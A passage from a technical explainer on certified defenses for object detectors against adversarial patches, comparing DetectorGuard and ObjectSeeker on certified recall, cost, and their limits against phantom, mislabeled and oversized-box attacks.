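Much of the problem comes from small objects. A window of 8 by 8 features depends on a square about 89 pixels wide, so an object 32 pixels wide and high fills only 13% of it. Most of the scores in the window then come from the background, and the total for the object's class may never reach the threshold. Among the 20 classes in PASCAL VOC, certified recall was closely related to average object size. With the perfect detector, certified recall against close-patches was about 60% for dogs, which tend to fill much of the picture, and 20.7% for all classes together.

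A patch can also corrupt a larger share of a small object's features. The formula for how many features a patch affects also applies to objects, so an object 32 pixels wide and high affects at most 64 features, and a patch on top of it can corrupt them all. For an object 60 pixels across, the patch can corrupt 64 of up to 144 features, or 44%. At 200 pixels, it can corrupt 64 of 841, or less than 8%. Objects smaller than a 64-by-64-pixel square make up 36.5% of objects in PASCAL VOC, 66.3% in MS COCO and 75.9% in KITTI.

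KITTI has the highest certified recall against far-patches despite its many small objects, but that recall falls by almost two thirds when the patch is close to the object. One possible reason is that Xiang and Mittal set T to 11 for KITTI, compared with 32 and 36 for the other datasets. A low threshold would let weak evidence of a small object form a cluster, but a nearby patch could eliminate that cluster by removing a few scores.

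Restricting the attacker to a smaller patch helps less than the reduction in area suggests. An 8-by-8-pixel patch has one sixteenth of the area of a 32-by-32 one, but by the formula it can corrupt 25 features, compared with 64 for the larger patch, because the receptive field is much larger than the patch. With the perfect detector on PASCAL VOC, the smaller patch raised certified recall by only 2.0 points for close-patches and 2.8 for over-patches.

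Xiang and Mittal expected these figures to improve as robust image classification advanced, because the objectness predictor can use any robust classifier with a computable lower bound on its scores. Xiang and colleagues instead built ObjectSeeker without a robust classifier, using only ordinary detectors.

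## How does ObjectSeeker guarantee detection without an alert?

ObjectSeeker runs an ordinary detector on many copies of the image, each with a different part blacked out. If a copy blacks out the whole patch, the attacker can't influence what the detector finds in that copy. ObjectSeeker adds the objects found in the copies to its output, so it never needs to withhold the output and raise an alert.

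### Masking the image from four sides

A defender who knew that the patch measured 32 by 32 pixels could try a mask of that size at every position, and one of the masks would cover the patch. Earlier certified masking defenses for image classifiers needed this kind of information about the patch's size. Xiang and colleagues avoid needing it by using much larger masks. ObjectSeeker draws k evenly spaced vertical lines and k horizontal lines across the image. Each line divides the image into two parts, and blacking out each part in turn gives two masked views. The 2k lines produce 4k masked views. With the default k of 30, the detector runs on 120 masked views and the full image.

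In a 620-by-620-pixel image, the lines are 20 pixels apart, and a square patch covering 1% of the image is 62 pixels wide. Suppose the patch occupies pixel columns 270 to 331. It lies between the lines at columns 260 and 340, so the view that blacks out everything from column 260 onward contains no patch pixels, and neither does the view that blacks out everything before column 340. Any line that does not cross the patch gives one such view. To appear in every view, a patch would have to cross all 60 lines and therefore span more than 93% of both the width and the height of the image.

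A useful view must also leave enough of the object for the detector to recognize. If the patch and the object are apart, a line between them gives a view that shows the whole object and none of the patch. For a far-patch, the gap is more than 10% of the image, and the lines are about 3% apart, so at least three lines fall in the gap.

If the patch lies on the object, every view that removes the patch also cuts off part of the object. Suppose a car occupies columns 200 to 399 and rows 250 to 349, and the patch occupies rows 270 to 331. The best views then show 60 of the car's 200 columns or 10 of its 100 rows, so the detector has to recognize the car from less than a third of it.

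### Filtering and merging the boxes

The detector may find the same object in dozens of views, and each extra box would count as a false positive. When Xiang and colleagues kept the duplicates, precision was very low even on clean images.

Duplicates are hard to recognize because they can look very different. One view may give a box around the left half of a motorbike, and another a box around the right half. IoU is a poor test here, since a box around the left half of an object has an IoU of only 0.5 with a box around all of it. ObjectSeeker uses intersection over area (IoA), the area that two boxes share divided by the area of the first:

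IoA(a, b) = |a ∩ b| / |a|

The IoA of the half box with the full box is 1, because the full box contains the entire half box. Boxes with different class labels have an IoA of 0, however much they overlap.

Xiang and colleagues use "base boxes" for the boxes from the full image and "masked boxes" for those from the masked views. ObjectSeeker discards a masked box if its IoA with some base box is above a threshold τ (0.6 by default). On a clean image, the base detector usually finds the object, so this step removes most of the masked boxes.

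A hiding attack removes the base box, so ObjectSeeker keeps the masked boxes around the hidden object. It groups them with DBSCAN, linking two boxes if more than 90% of either one lies inside the other, and replaces each group with the union of its boxes. In the paper's example, the detector finds a motorbike in the full image and in eight masked views, and ObjectSeeker returns only the base box. Under attack, the detector finds the motorbike in just three masked views, and ObjectSeeker merges those three boxes into one.

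The output contains all the base boxes and all the merged masked boxes. ObjectSeeker doesn't require a masked box to match a base box, because the attacker may have suppressed the base box. It also doesn't require the other masked views to contain the same box, because the patch is still visible in some of them and could suppress a correct detection there. As a result, a false box found in a single view can also reach the output.

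### How much of the object the output covers

ObjectSeeker's certificate states how much of the true object a box in the output must cover. For a true box b_gt and a threshold T, the guarantee is that

for every x′ in A(x), there is a box b′ in the output with IoA(b_gt, b′) > T.

The denominator is now the area of the true box, so T is the share of the object that the output box must cover.

Let b_m be a masked box from a view that removes the patch. The pixels in that view are the same whatever the attacker prints, so the detector always returns b_m. The attacker may control every base box and every masked box from a view where part of the patch is visible, so the proof must show that no combination of other boxes can remove b_m without leaving another box on the object.

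If no base box causes the filter to discard b_m, then b_m goes into a group and the output contains the union of that group. This union covers everything that b_m covered.

If the filter does discard b_m, some base box b_b with the same label must share more than τ|b_m| of area with it. Part of this shared area may lie outside the true object, but no more than the part of b_m that lies outside it, written |b_m \ b_gt|. The rest must lie on the object:

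|b_b ∩ b_gt| > τ|b_m| − |b_m \ b_gt|

Dividing by the area of the true box gives a lower bound on the share of the object that b_b covers:

L = (τ|b_m| − |b_m \ b_gt|) / |b_gt|

Suppose the true box covers 10,000 pixels and a masked box covers 5,000, of which 500 lie outside the true box. With τ at 0.6, any base box that removes the masked box must share more than 3,000 pixels with it. At most 500 of those lie outside the true box, so the base box covers more than 2,500 pixels of the true box, and L is 0.25. If the masked box survives the filter, it covers 4,500 pixels, or 45% of the true box. Since the attacker can choose the worse case, the proof uses 0.25. This is enough for a certificate at T = 0 but not at T = 0.3.

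The procedure checks every patch position in the threat model. For each position, it searches for a box with L above T in the views that remove the patch. It certifies the object only if this search succeeds at every position. The views it relies on can differ between patch positions and between objects in the same image.

At T = 0, the bound only has to be positive, which with τ at 0.6 means that more than 40% of the masked box must lie on the object. The box can be very small. If a detector recognized a car from one wheel and drew a box around just that wheel, the box could still provide the certificate.

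The guarantee also allows a box to be far too large. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that a box covering the entire image has an IoA of 1 with every object of its class. An attacker could make the detector return an image-sized box labeled "car", which would cause ObjectSeeker to discard the correct masked box. The certificate would still hold, but the operator would learn only that there is a car somewhere in the image.

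### Certified recall in the same test

Xiang and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker with two detectors, YOLOR and a version of Mask R-CNN built on Swin Transformer, neither of which needed special training. They ran DetectorGuard with the same detectors, a patch covering 1% of the image and the same definitions of far, close and over. Since DetectorGuard does not guarantee labels, they also tested a version of ObjectSeeker that ignores labels when it removes duplicates. The table gives the YOLOR results for T = 0 and a clean recall of 0.8 on PASCAL VOC and 0.6 on MS COCO.

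| Dataset | Defense | Guarantees the label | Far | Close | Over | Clean AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | ObjectSeeker | Yes | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% | 92.9% |
| PASCAL VOC | ObjectSeeker | No | 61.9% | 49.8% | 21.5% | 93.2% |
| PASCAL VOC | DetectorGuard | No | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% | 93.0% |
| MS COCO | ObjectSeeker | Yes | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% | 69.3% |
| MS COCO | ObjectSeeker | No | 44.6% | 31.8% | 18.1% | 69.8% |
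| MS COCO | DetectorGuard | No | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 69.6% |

Without the label guarantee, ObjectSeeker certified almost twice as many objects as DetectorGuard on PASCAL VOC and three to six times as many on MS COCO. Guaranteeing the label lowered certified recall by about three percentage points. It also lowered clean AP slightly, because a detector given only part of an object may confuse a motorbike with a bicycle or a car with a bus, and a masked box with the wrong label doesn't count as a duplicate.

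In the shared test, ObjectSeeker's figure is 1.8 times that of Xiang and Mittal's defense, even though ObjectSeeker also guarantees the label. Comparing ObjectSeeker's 58.9% with the 24.6% that Xiang and Mittal had reported for far patches would overstate the improvement as 2.4-fold, because they had used a different detector, a smaller patch and other definitions of the patch positions.

Results also depend on the base detector. With Swin, ObjectSeeker certified 68.0% of objects against far-patches on PASCAL VOC, nine points more than with YOLOR, but 34.9% on MS COCO, nearly seven points fewer than with YOLOR. On KITTI, a dataset of road scenes, it certified 82.3% against far-patches with YOLOR, compared with 24.2% for DetectorGuard. The 82.3% can exceed the clean recall of 80% because a clean detection needs an IoU above 0.5, while the certificate at T = 0 requires only a box on any part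 of the object. Against over-patches on KITTI, ObjectSeeker certified only 10.3%.

Even against far-patches, many objects that the detector finds in a clean image have no certificate. One likely reason is that ObjectSeeker uses a higher confidence threshold for masked boxes than for base boxes. For YOLOR on PASCAL VOC, a base threshold of 0.5 gives a masked-box threshold of 0.9. Lowering the masked-box threshold would certify more objects but add more false boxes on clean images. The detector also loses context in the masked views, and an object gets no certificate if any one patch position leaves no view with a good enough box.

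Over-patches remain the hardest case, partly because 9.7% of objects in PASCAL VOC and 47.2% of those in MS COCO are smaller than the patch. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that certified recall against over-patches is still limited, though higher than DetectorGuard's.

### Requiring more than a sliver

The figures in the table would be less useful if they relied mostly on boxes that touch only a corner of the object, so Xiang and colleagues measured certified recall at values of T up to 0.9. Recall hardly changed until T became large for far-patches and close-patches, but it fell at much lower values for over-patches. An attacker can put an over-patch in the middle of an object, so any view without the patch shows only one side of the object.

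Certified recall must fall to zero as T rises, because L can't exceed τ. L equals τ when the masked box matches the true box exactly. With τ at 0.6, the procedure can't certify any object at T = 0.6 or above, even if the detector draws perfect boxes in every view.

Averaged over the values of T for YOLOR on PASCAL VOC, certified recall was 34.5% for far-patches, 25.7% for close-patches and 4.35% for over-patches. If certified recall against far-patches had stayed at 58.9% up to T = 0.6 and then dropped to zero, the average would have been about 35.3%. The measured 34.5% is very close to that, so most far-patch certificates must guarantee substantial coverage of the object. For over-patches, the same calculation gives 10.8%, well above the measured 4.35%, so many of those certificates guarantee coverage of only a small part of the object.

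Raising τ would raise the ceiling, but the filter would remove fewer duplicates, which would lower clean AP. The right value of T depends on the application. Xiang and colleagues suggest that T = 0 may be good enough for counting objects or detecting traffic signs, while a robot that must steer around large obstacles may need a higher value.

### Other patches

Xiang and colleagues increased the patch from 1% to 10% of the image without changing ObjectSeeker's settings. Certified recall against far-patches and close-patches barely changed, because a larger patch that doesn't touch the object still leaves views that show the object but not the patch. Against over-patches, certified recall fell gradually as the patch grew.

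Patch shape also had little effect. For rectangular patches of the same area, with width-to-height ratios from 16:1 to 1:16, certified recall stayed within 0.1 points for far-patches and close-patches, and ranged from 16.8% to 21.3% for over-patches. A certificate against one rectangle also applies to any shape that fits inside it.

Two patches are harder to defend against, because a single line may not have both on the same side, so a mask can remove one and leave the other. Xiang and colleagues applied every pair of masks from a set of 40 against two patches that each covered 0.5% of the image. On 200 images, they reported certified recall of 51.7% for far-patches, 24.6% for close-patches and 5.1% for over-patches. But they checked only one in every 2,500 pairs of patch positions, so these figures are estimates that a full check could lower but not raise.

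Zheng and colleagues note that the computation ObjectSeeker needs grows exponentially with the number of patches. In their benchmark, adding a second patch lowered AP with ObjectSeeker by only 0.25 points. *PAD* (2024), which introduced one of the empirical defenses in that benchmark, reports much larger drops under other attacks. ObjectSeeker's mAP fell from 95.96 on clean images to between 4.61 and 71.32 under the eleven attacks tested. *PAD* attributes this to the use of several patches and to attacks with goals other than hiding, neither of which ObjectSeeker's proof covers.

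### The cost in computation

With k at 30, ObjectSeeker runs the detector 121 times per image, which makes it much slower than DetectorGuard. Xiang and colleagues found that DetectorGuard certifies more objects when the computing budget is less than about 20 times what the undefended detector uses, and that ObjectSeeker does much better with a larger budget.

The number of lines can be reduced. More lines allow a mask to fit the patch more closely, but the benefit becomes very small above 30. With k at 10, the detector has to process only 41 images. Reducing the width of the input from 1,280 to 640 pixels saves more time, and the masked views can run in parallel:

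| Setting with k = 10 | Time per image |
|---|---|
| 1,280-pixel images, one graphics processor | 770.6 ms |
| 1,280-pixel images, eight graphics processors | 117.4 ms |
| 640-pixel images, eight graphics processors | 39.6 ms |

The last setting allows about 25 images per second. Certified recall fell from 58.8% to 58.4% when the images shrank from 1,280 to 640 pixels, but to 41.2% at 320 pixels. At that speed, a site with ten cameras would need 80 of these processors to run the defense on every frame. Xiang and colleagues suggest using ObjectSeeker on recorded video, where delay matters less, or on only some frames from a live camera.

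Vehicles have little capacity for this much extra computation. *ARES*, an object detection framework for autonomous vehicles, is motivated by the amount of computation certified detection requires, and it runs by default in a fast, less secure mode. A frame processed in such a mode presumably has no certificate, so an attack could succeed before the system switches to the slower one.

### Four kinds of guarantee against hiding

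Xiang and colleagues classify guarantees against hiding by whether the defense may raise an alert instead of returning boxes, and by whether the box must meet an IoA or an IoU standard. This gives four combinations.

| | May raise an alert | Must return a box |
|---|---|---|
| IoA: covers part of the object | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker |
| IoU: matches the object's position and size | No known defense | ObjectSeeker's IoU variant |

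Under the IoA standard, the guarantees in the top row are equivalent, although an operator would usually prefer a box to an alert. Suppose DetectorGuard returned an image-sized box for every class whenever it would otherwise have raised an alert. Every real object would then be inside a box with its own label, so the modified DetectorGuard would meet the IoA standard without ever raising an alert, and it would certify exactly the same objects as before. It would still not guarantee the label, because a wrongly labeled box on the object can prevent the alert that these boxes replace.

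The benefit of getting a box from ObjectSeeker is therefore practical and not part of the proof. When DetectorGuard raises a false alert on a clean image, the operator gets no boxes, and the modified version would give only useless ones. ObjectSeeker still returns its ordinary boxes. ObjectSeeker strengthens the guarantee itself by including the label, allowing a higher T and certifying many more objects.

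An IoU standard rules out image-sized boxes, because the object fills only a small part of them. Xiang and colleagues built a variant of ObjectSeeker that meets this standard for far-patches. It separates masked boxes well away from the mask, which should show whole objects, from those close to the mask or overlapping it, which may show only fragments. For boxes around whole objects, it removes a duplicate only if its IoU with another box is above 0.8. It handles the fragments with IoA, as before.

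The bound for this variant uses three areas. A is the part of the true box that the masked box misses, B is the part that they share, and C is the part of the masked box outside the true box. Any box that removes the masked box as a duplicate must have an IoU with the true box above

(τB − (1 − τ)C) / (A + B + C).

Suppose a masked box covers 9,500 of the object's 10,000 pixels and extends 500 pixels beyond it. With τ at 0.8, the bound is (7,600 − 100)/10,500, or about 0.71, which is enough for a certificate at an IoU of 0.5. The masked box in the earlier example shared only 4,500 pixels with the object, so its bound would be (3,600 − 100)/10,500, or about 0.33, which is too low. A fragment of an object is enough for an IoA certificate but usually not for an IoU one.

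With YOLOR and an IoU threshold of 0.5, the variant certified 48.3% of objects against far-patches on PASCAL VOC and 37.8% on MS COCO. That is 10.6 and 3.7 points lower than under the IoA standard at T = 0, so most of the objects certified under IoA are still certified under the stricter test. With Swin, the variant certified 34.9% on PASCAL VOC and 28.6% on MS COCO. The PASCAL VOC result is about half the IoA figure of 68.0%, which suggests that many of Swin's boxes were in roughly the right place but did not fit the object closely enough. Xiang and colleagues give no IoU results for close-patches or over-patches, which they say are much harder to certify against.

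### Certified defenses since ObjectSeeker

No published certified defense against hiding appears to have beaten ObjectSeeker's figures as of October 2026. *adv patch paper list* (2021), a running bibliography of patch attacks and defenses, includes only DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker in its section on certified defenses for detectors. Its author stopped tracking new papers around January 2024, so it is weak evidence about later work. But Zheng and colleagues still chose these two as the certified defenses in their 2025 comparison.

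More recent research on certified patch defenses has focused on image classifiers. *CertMask* (2025) studies mask coverage, which determines how many views such a defense needs. Zhou and colleagues extend certified detection to images that the classifier mislabels or whose masked copies receive different labels. *MRCert* (2026) addresses certification after deployment, when an image may already contain a patch. Certification of this kind would be useful for detectors too, since ObjectSeeker's procedure needs a clean image and the true boxes. None of these methods gives certified recall for objects with boxes, so their results can't be compared with ObjectSeeker's.

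*PatchDEMUX* (2025) comes closer to object detection. It certifies multi-label classifiers, which list all the classes present in an image, using a masking method developed for single-label classifiers. Under the IoA standard, a correct label for the whole image is equivalent to an image-sized box with that label. Such a classifier can show that an image contains a car, but not where the car is or whether there are several.

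Gu, Yoon and Jafarnejadsani (2025) claim provable robustness for a later detector defense in *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation*. They add a layer to a YOLO detector and train that layer to find patches. This training doesn't prove that the layer will recognize every possible patch, and an attacker may be able to compute one that it misses. They also report accuracy instead of certified recall, so their result doesn't show an improvement over ObjectSeeker.

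## What can an attacker still do with false detections?

One guarantee requires the output to include a box on the object, and DetectorGuard's requires a box or an alert. Neither limits what else the output may contain. Suppose all five vehicles in the yard, four cars and a truck, have certificates against the patch in view. The table lists some outputs that would satisfy those certificates, with precision and recall calculated by the usual IoU rule.

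| Output | Precision | Recall | Satisfies DetectorGuard's guarantee | Satisfies ObjectSeeker's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five correct boxes | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| Five correct boxes and 20 phantoms | 0.20 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| A correct box and a wrongly labeled box on each vehicle | 0.50 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| An image-sized "car" box and an image-sized "truck" box | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
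| An image-sized "dog" box | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| An alert and no boxes | Undefined | 0 | Yes | No |

These rows follow from the definitions and don't show that any known patch can produce such outputs. Certified recall is 5/5 for every output marked "Yes", so it can't distinguish the first row from the others.

Clean precision penalizes unnecessary boxes, but only on images without a patch. Xiang and colleagues use this penalty to answer the objection that a defense could meet the IoA standard by always returning image-sized boxes. If a defense added one such box for each of the 20 classes in PASCAL VOC to the five correct boxes in the yard, its precision on the clean image would be 5/25, or 0.20. But a detector that added 100 phantoms to every patched image and none to clean images would have the same clean AP and certified recall as one that never added any.

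### Phantoms pass through both defenses

If a patch on empty ground makes DetectorGuard's base detector report a car, DetectorGuard keeps the box even if its objectness predictor finds nothing there. Xiang and Mittal acknowledge in a footnote that a false-positive attack can cause this mismatch.

DetectorGuard has no step that deletes an individual box. A phantom box can't cause an alert either, because boxes only remove 1s from the objectness map. So any phantom that fools the base detector also gets past DetectorGuard, unless objectness outside the boxes triggers an alert.

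ObjectSeeker also lets these phantoms through, because it filters only masked boxes and never discards a base box. Its masked views give the attacker more chances to create phantoms. In the earlier example of a 62-pixel patch near the middle of a 620-pixel image, suppose the patch covers rows 270 to 331 as well as columns 270 to 331. Of the 120 masked views, 54 remove the patch completely, 54 show all of it and 12 show part of it. A phantom attack can succeed if the phantom appears in just one view with the patch, whereas a hiding attack on a certified object fails because at least one view without the patch gives a good enough box. Xiang and colleagues recognize that an attacker can add malicious boxes in views with the patch, but they consider only whether those boxes could remove a correct detection.

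The main obstacle for the attacker is the higher confidence threshold for masked boxes. If γ_b is the threshold for base boxes, the threshold for masked boxes is

γ_m = max(α, γ_b + (1 − γ_b)β),

where Xiang and colleagues choose α and β for each detector and dataset. With γ_b at 0.5, γ_m is 0.75 for YOLOR on MS COCO, lower than the 0.9 on PASCAL VOC. A phantom that scores 0.6 in every view therefore reaches the output only through the full image. The masked views help the attacker only if blacking out part of the scene raises the phantom's score enough to pass the higher threshold. The 54 views also contain the same patch, so they are far from 54 independent chances.

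Repeated phantoms with the same label usually merge into one box because ObjectSeeker groups overlapping masked boxes. It does not group boxes with different labels, so a patch that looked like a car in some views and a truck in others could add one phantom of each kind.

### A second label on the same object

Suppose a patch on the truck makes the base detector label it "car", while the masked views without the patch still give a box labeled "truck". ObjectSeeker treats boxes with different labels as having no overlap, so the "car" box can't remove the "truck" box. The output contains both boxes, and the certificate holds because the "truck" box is correct.

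ObjectSeeker's label guarantee therefore ensures that the right label appears on the object, but other labels may appear there too. The output doesn't show which label came from the attacker. The variant of ObjectSeeker that ignores labels lacks this guarantee and could do worse, discarding the "truck" box as a duplicate and returning only the "car" box. DetectorGuard would also return only the "car" box, since it never corrects the base detector's labels.

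Xiang and colleagues compare robust detection to list decoding, where a decoder returns several candidate messages and guarantees that the right one is among them. Similarly, they say, some subset of the returned boxes should match all the true objects. A short list is useful because it leaves the recipient few candidates to choose from. ObjectSeeker's guarantee doesn't limit how many boxes are returned, so an attacker could in principle also put every other label in the dataset on the truck.

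### Boxes that are far too large

Both certificates also allow image-sized boxes. This weakness is more serious in DetectorGuard because its guarantee ignores labels. A single image-sized box of any class accounts for all the objectness in the map, so it prevents an alert and counts as detecting part of every object. Against ObjectSeeker, the attacker would need one large box for each class they wanted to hide.

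An attacker could use one large false box to hide how many objects there are. Suppose one patch removes the base boxes around all four cars in the yard and adds an image-sized "car" box. ObjectSeeker discards every masked box labeled "car", because each one lies inside the large box. It then reports one car instead of four, although all four certificates hold. Raising T, the share of the object that a box must cover, does not help, because the large box covers every car completely.

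The large box can appear in a masked view alone, because ObjectSeeker also merges masked boxes that lie inside one another. In the 620-pixel image, one masked view hides only the first 20 columns, leaving 97% of the image visible. Suppose the patch makes the detector draw a "car" box around everything visible in that view, with confidence above γ_m. No ordinary base box covers 60% of this box, so the filter keeps it. The correct masked boxes lie inside it and merge into it. Neither paper describes this attack, but the merging rule allows it, and the certificates would still hold.

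The IoU variant of ObjectSeeker offers some protection, because each object it certifies gets a box of roughly the right size and position. The output can still include a false box as large as the image.

It is unclear whether a small patch can produce such large boxes. The proofs assume the detector can return anything when a patch is visible, but the phantom stop signs in Zhao and colleagues' tests appeared where the poster was. To report an image-sized phantom, the detector would have to misjudge the object's size as well as its presence.

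### Provoking an alert

An attacker can also make DetectorGuard withhold all its boxes. Clipping sets no upper limit on scores, so a patch on empty ground could raise the objectness there until the explainer finds a cluster without a box.

The attacker may not need very high scores. Suppose a score of 1 for "car" at every feature in the image is just enough to set the map's cells to 1. Each cell's sum combines 64 window totals of 64 features each, or 4,096 contributions. If an 8-by-8 block of features is corrupted, a cell near the middle receives 2,304 of its contributions from the block, and each of the 29 cells within 3 cells of it receives at least 1,728. Scores slightly above 4,096/1,728, or about 2.4, throughout the block would therefore set all 29 cells to 1 and form a cluster, even if every other score in the image were zero. Features at the edge of the block depend on only a narrow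 strip of the patch and might not reach 2.4, but higher scores in the middle could make up for them.

The attacker must also keep the base detector from putting a box around the patch, since that box would account for the objectness. The patch therefore needs a pattern that the robust classifier recognizes as an object but the base detector does not. Xiang and Mittal did not test such an attack and measured alerts only on clean images.

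DetectorGuard's scoring penalizes alerts on clean images but counts them as successes on patched ones. If an attacker triggered an alert in the yard, the operator would receive no boxes for the five vehicles, but certified recall would still be 5/5. The alert would still be correct, because an adversarial patch really is in view. ObjectSeeker never raises alerts, so this attack doesn't work on it.

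### Tests of phantom attacks

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often phantom attacks succeed against DetectorGuard or ObjectSeeker. In *DisPatch*, Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test of five empirical defenses, using 873 photographs from *APRICOT* that each show a printed patch designed to create a false object. They left out ObjectSeeker because it was designed to stop hiding attacks, and they did not test DetectorGuard.

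Without a defense, the attack produced a false box on the patch in 42.4% of cases when any label counted, and in 8.2% when the label had to be the one the attacker wanted. Ma and colleagues counted only boxes with a confidence above 0.3. DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker both keep the base detector's false boxes, so these rates are a reasonable first estimate for them. Alerts could lower the rate for DetectorGuard, and extra boxes from the masked views could raise it for ObjectSeeker. A higher confidence threshold would lower the rate for both defenses.

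The empirical defenses reduced these attacks but didn't stop them. DisPatch, which uses an image-generating model to replace suspicious regions, had the best result when any label counted, at 24.8%. PAD blacks out the patches it finds, and the detectors Faster R-CNN and SSD sometimes reported the black areas as objects. ObjectSeeker blacks out much larger areas, so its masks might also cause false boxes, although the high threshold for masked boxes should remove many of them.

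Ma and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker against hiding attacks, with a patch on every person in the image. Under one attack on Faster R-CNN, mAP was 0.184 with ObjectSeeker and 0.510 without it. *PAD* also reports cases in which ObjectSeeker did worse than no defense. In Ma and colleagues' test, average recall also fell, from 0.546 to 0.152, which shouldn't happen if ObjectSeeker keeps every base box and uses the same confidence threshold. The comparison probably used a higher threshold for ObjectSeeker, so the low mAP can't be taken as a measure of how many false boxes ObjectSeeker adds under attack. Most of these images also contained several patches, which ObjectSeeker's standard certificates don't cover.

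### How much this counts against the defenses

Neither defense is presented as a way to stop phantoms, and Xiang and colleagues did not study attackers who also try to increase false positives, leaving that to future work. An undefended detector is already vulnerable to phantoms, wrong labels and oversized boxes. DetectorGuard adds no boxes of its own, so the only new thing an attacker can do is trigger an alert. ObjectSeeker may let through some extra phantoms from its masked views, but it recovers many objects that a patch would otherwise hide.

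The defenses also reduced AP on clean images only slightly in Xiang and colleagues' tests, by at most 1.4 percentage points with ObjectSeeker and 1.3 with DetectorGuard.

Ma and colleagues found a larger drop in mAP for ObjectSeeker on clean photographs of people. It scored 7.7 points below undefended Faster R-CNN and 2.9 points below DETR, a transformer-based detector. Average recall fell here too, so a higher confidence threshold may again explain part of the difference. Xiang and colleagues warn that α and β need adjusting for each detector and dataset, so an operator can't assume a loss of only one or two points without testing the defense on their own images.

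## Can a detector be guaranteed against phantom objects?

A detector can be guaranteed against some phantom objects, but a detector guaranteed against all of them would also miss real objects. An attacker can put anything on a patch, including a photograph of a car, and the detector can't tell some of those photographs from real cars.

### Why no guarantee can cover every phantom

Let x be a clean image of the yard with bare ground in region r. Suppose someone proves that no x′ in A(x) makes the detector report a box in r. A(x) includes an image identical to the photograph the camera would take if a small, real car stood in r. The detector returns the same output for identical inputs, so it would report no box for the real car either.

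The argument works only if r contains the whole car and everything the car changes in the image, such as its shadow. It doesn't apply to a car that extends beyond r, because the attacker can't change the pixels outside r. Allowing alerts doesn't remove the problem, since a small real car would then either go unreported or cause a false alert. Video, a second camera or radar might distinguish the car from the picture, but a single image contains nothing that does. The same limit applies to a decoy that looks like a real target on camera.

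A guarantee against phantom objects can therefore either exempt the patch's own location or cover it and give up detecting real objects small enough to fit inside the patch. Nearly half of the objects in MS COCO are smaller than the patch in ObjectSeeker's tests, so the second option would miss many real objects.

An exempting guarantee could read as follows:

for every x′ in A(x), each box in the output either matches a real object or overlaps the patch.

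An image-sized box overlaps every patch, so a useful version of the guarantee would require at least a share q of any phantom box to lie on the patch. The box's area then can't exceed the patch's area divided by q. With q at 0.5 and a 62-by-62-pixel patch, the largest phantom allowed would cover 7,688 pixels, or 2% of a 620-by-620-pixel image.

### Any view or every view

A defense could reject some phantoms by combining ObjectSeeker's masked views differently. The example below is derived from how the views work, and Xiang and colleagues do not propose it as a defense.

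Suppose the image is a strip of 12 columns, with cuts after columns 3, 6 and 9. Each cut gives two views, one showing only the columns to its left and the other only the columns to its right. The patch is in column 2, a real truck is in columns 7 and 8, and the attacker wants the detector to report a phantom object in columns 11 and 12.

| View | Visible columns | Shows the patch | Shows the truck | Shows columns 11 and 12 |
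|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 1–12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Left of the first cut | 1–3 | Yes | No | No |
| Right of the first cut | 4–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Left of the second cut | 1–6 | Yes | No | No |
| Right of the second cut | 7–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Left of the third cut | 1–9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Right of the third cut | 10–12 | No | No | Yes |

As in the proofs for hiding attacks, we assume that the detector may return anything in a view that contains the patch. We also assume that it finds the truck in every patch-free view that shows it.

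One rule is to report every object the detector finds in any view, which is roughly what ObjectSeeker does. Two of the views that show the truck don't contain the patch, so the truck is always in the output. But the output can also contain the phantom, because the phantom only has to appear in the full image.

A stricter rule reports a box only if the detector finds it in every view that shows the box's whole area. This rejects the phantom, because three views show columns 11 and 12 without the patch. It also misses the truck, because the attacker can suppress its detection in the full image or in the view of columns 1 to 9. A phantom in column 2, on the patch itself, passes both rules because every view of that column contains the patch.

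The every-view rule supports a proof similar to ObjectSeeker's. If a cut separates a location from the patch, one view shows that location without the patch, and the attacker cannot change that view. If the detector finds nothing at that location in the same view of the clean image, no patch pattern can add a phantom there. A certification procedure would repeat this check for every patch position.

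The area where phantoms can survive is somewhat larger than the patch. In the 620-pixel image with lines 20 pixels apart, the nearest usable lines around a patch in columns and rows 270 to 331 form an 80-by-80-pixel square. The rule can reject any box that doesn't touch this square, because a line separates the box from the patch. The rule can't reject an image-sized phantom, because only the full image shows all of it. Requiring each partial view to contain a matching part of the box would help, but it would also remove real objects that the detector can't recognize from a fragment.

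The every-view rule gives up the hiding guarantee completely, because the full image always contains the patch and the attacker needs to suppress an object in only one view. The rule would also miss objects when there is no attack. A car in columns 200 to 399 and rows 250 to 349 is fully visible in 46 masked views and the full image. If the detector found the car in each view with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, it would find it in all 47 only 62% of the time. The views are very similar, so the loss would probably be smaller, but a single miss would still delete the box.

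A vote among the views can guarantee that real objects are kept and phantoms are rejected only if every permitted patch is visible in fewer than half of the views of a place. ObjectSeeker's views each keep a large part of the image, so they don't meet this condition when the patch is near the object. Requiring a box to appear in two views would keep the truck, because two of the four views that show it lack the patch, and would reject the phantom in columns 11 and 12, because only one of the four views that show those columns contains the patch. But if the patch is in column 5, only one of the four views of columns 7 and 8 lacks it. A real truck there might appear in just one view, while a phantom in the same place could appear in three.

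A defense could also return two lists, one from each rule, without running the detector more times than ObjectSeeker does. In the attacked strip, the any-view list could contain the truck and the phantom, while the every-view list could be empty. In a clean strip, both lists should contain only the truck. The operator could look more closely at any box that appears on the first list but not the second, whereas DetectorGuard's alert covers the whole image. The operator would still need another way to tell whether that box is the truck or the phantom, and the lists would sometimes differ on clean images too.

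### A second classifier for each box

Xiang and Mittal propose an extension to DetectorGuard that removes phantoms in a different way. It crops the image to each box that the base detector returns and passes the crop to a robust image classifier. If the classifier labels the crop "background", the extension deletes the box. Otherwise it keeps the box and replaces its label with the classifier's.

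How well this works depends on how much of the box the patch fills. If the patch covers little or none of the box, the box contains mostly real background and the classifier will probably reject it. If the patch fills most of the box, the classifier may also accept the phantom. Xiang and Mittal consider this acceptable because the box correctly locates the patch, and they argue that a patch has no defined class label. Their proposal therefore exempts such boxes, though the operator would still see a box labeled "car" where there is no car.

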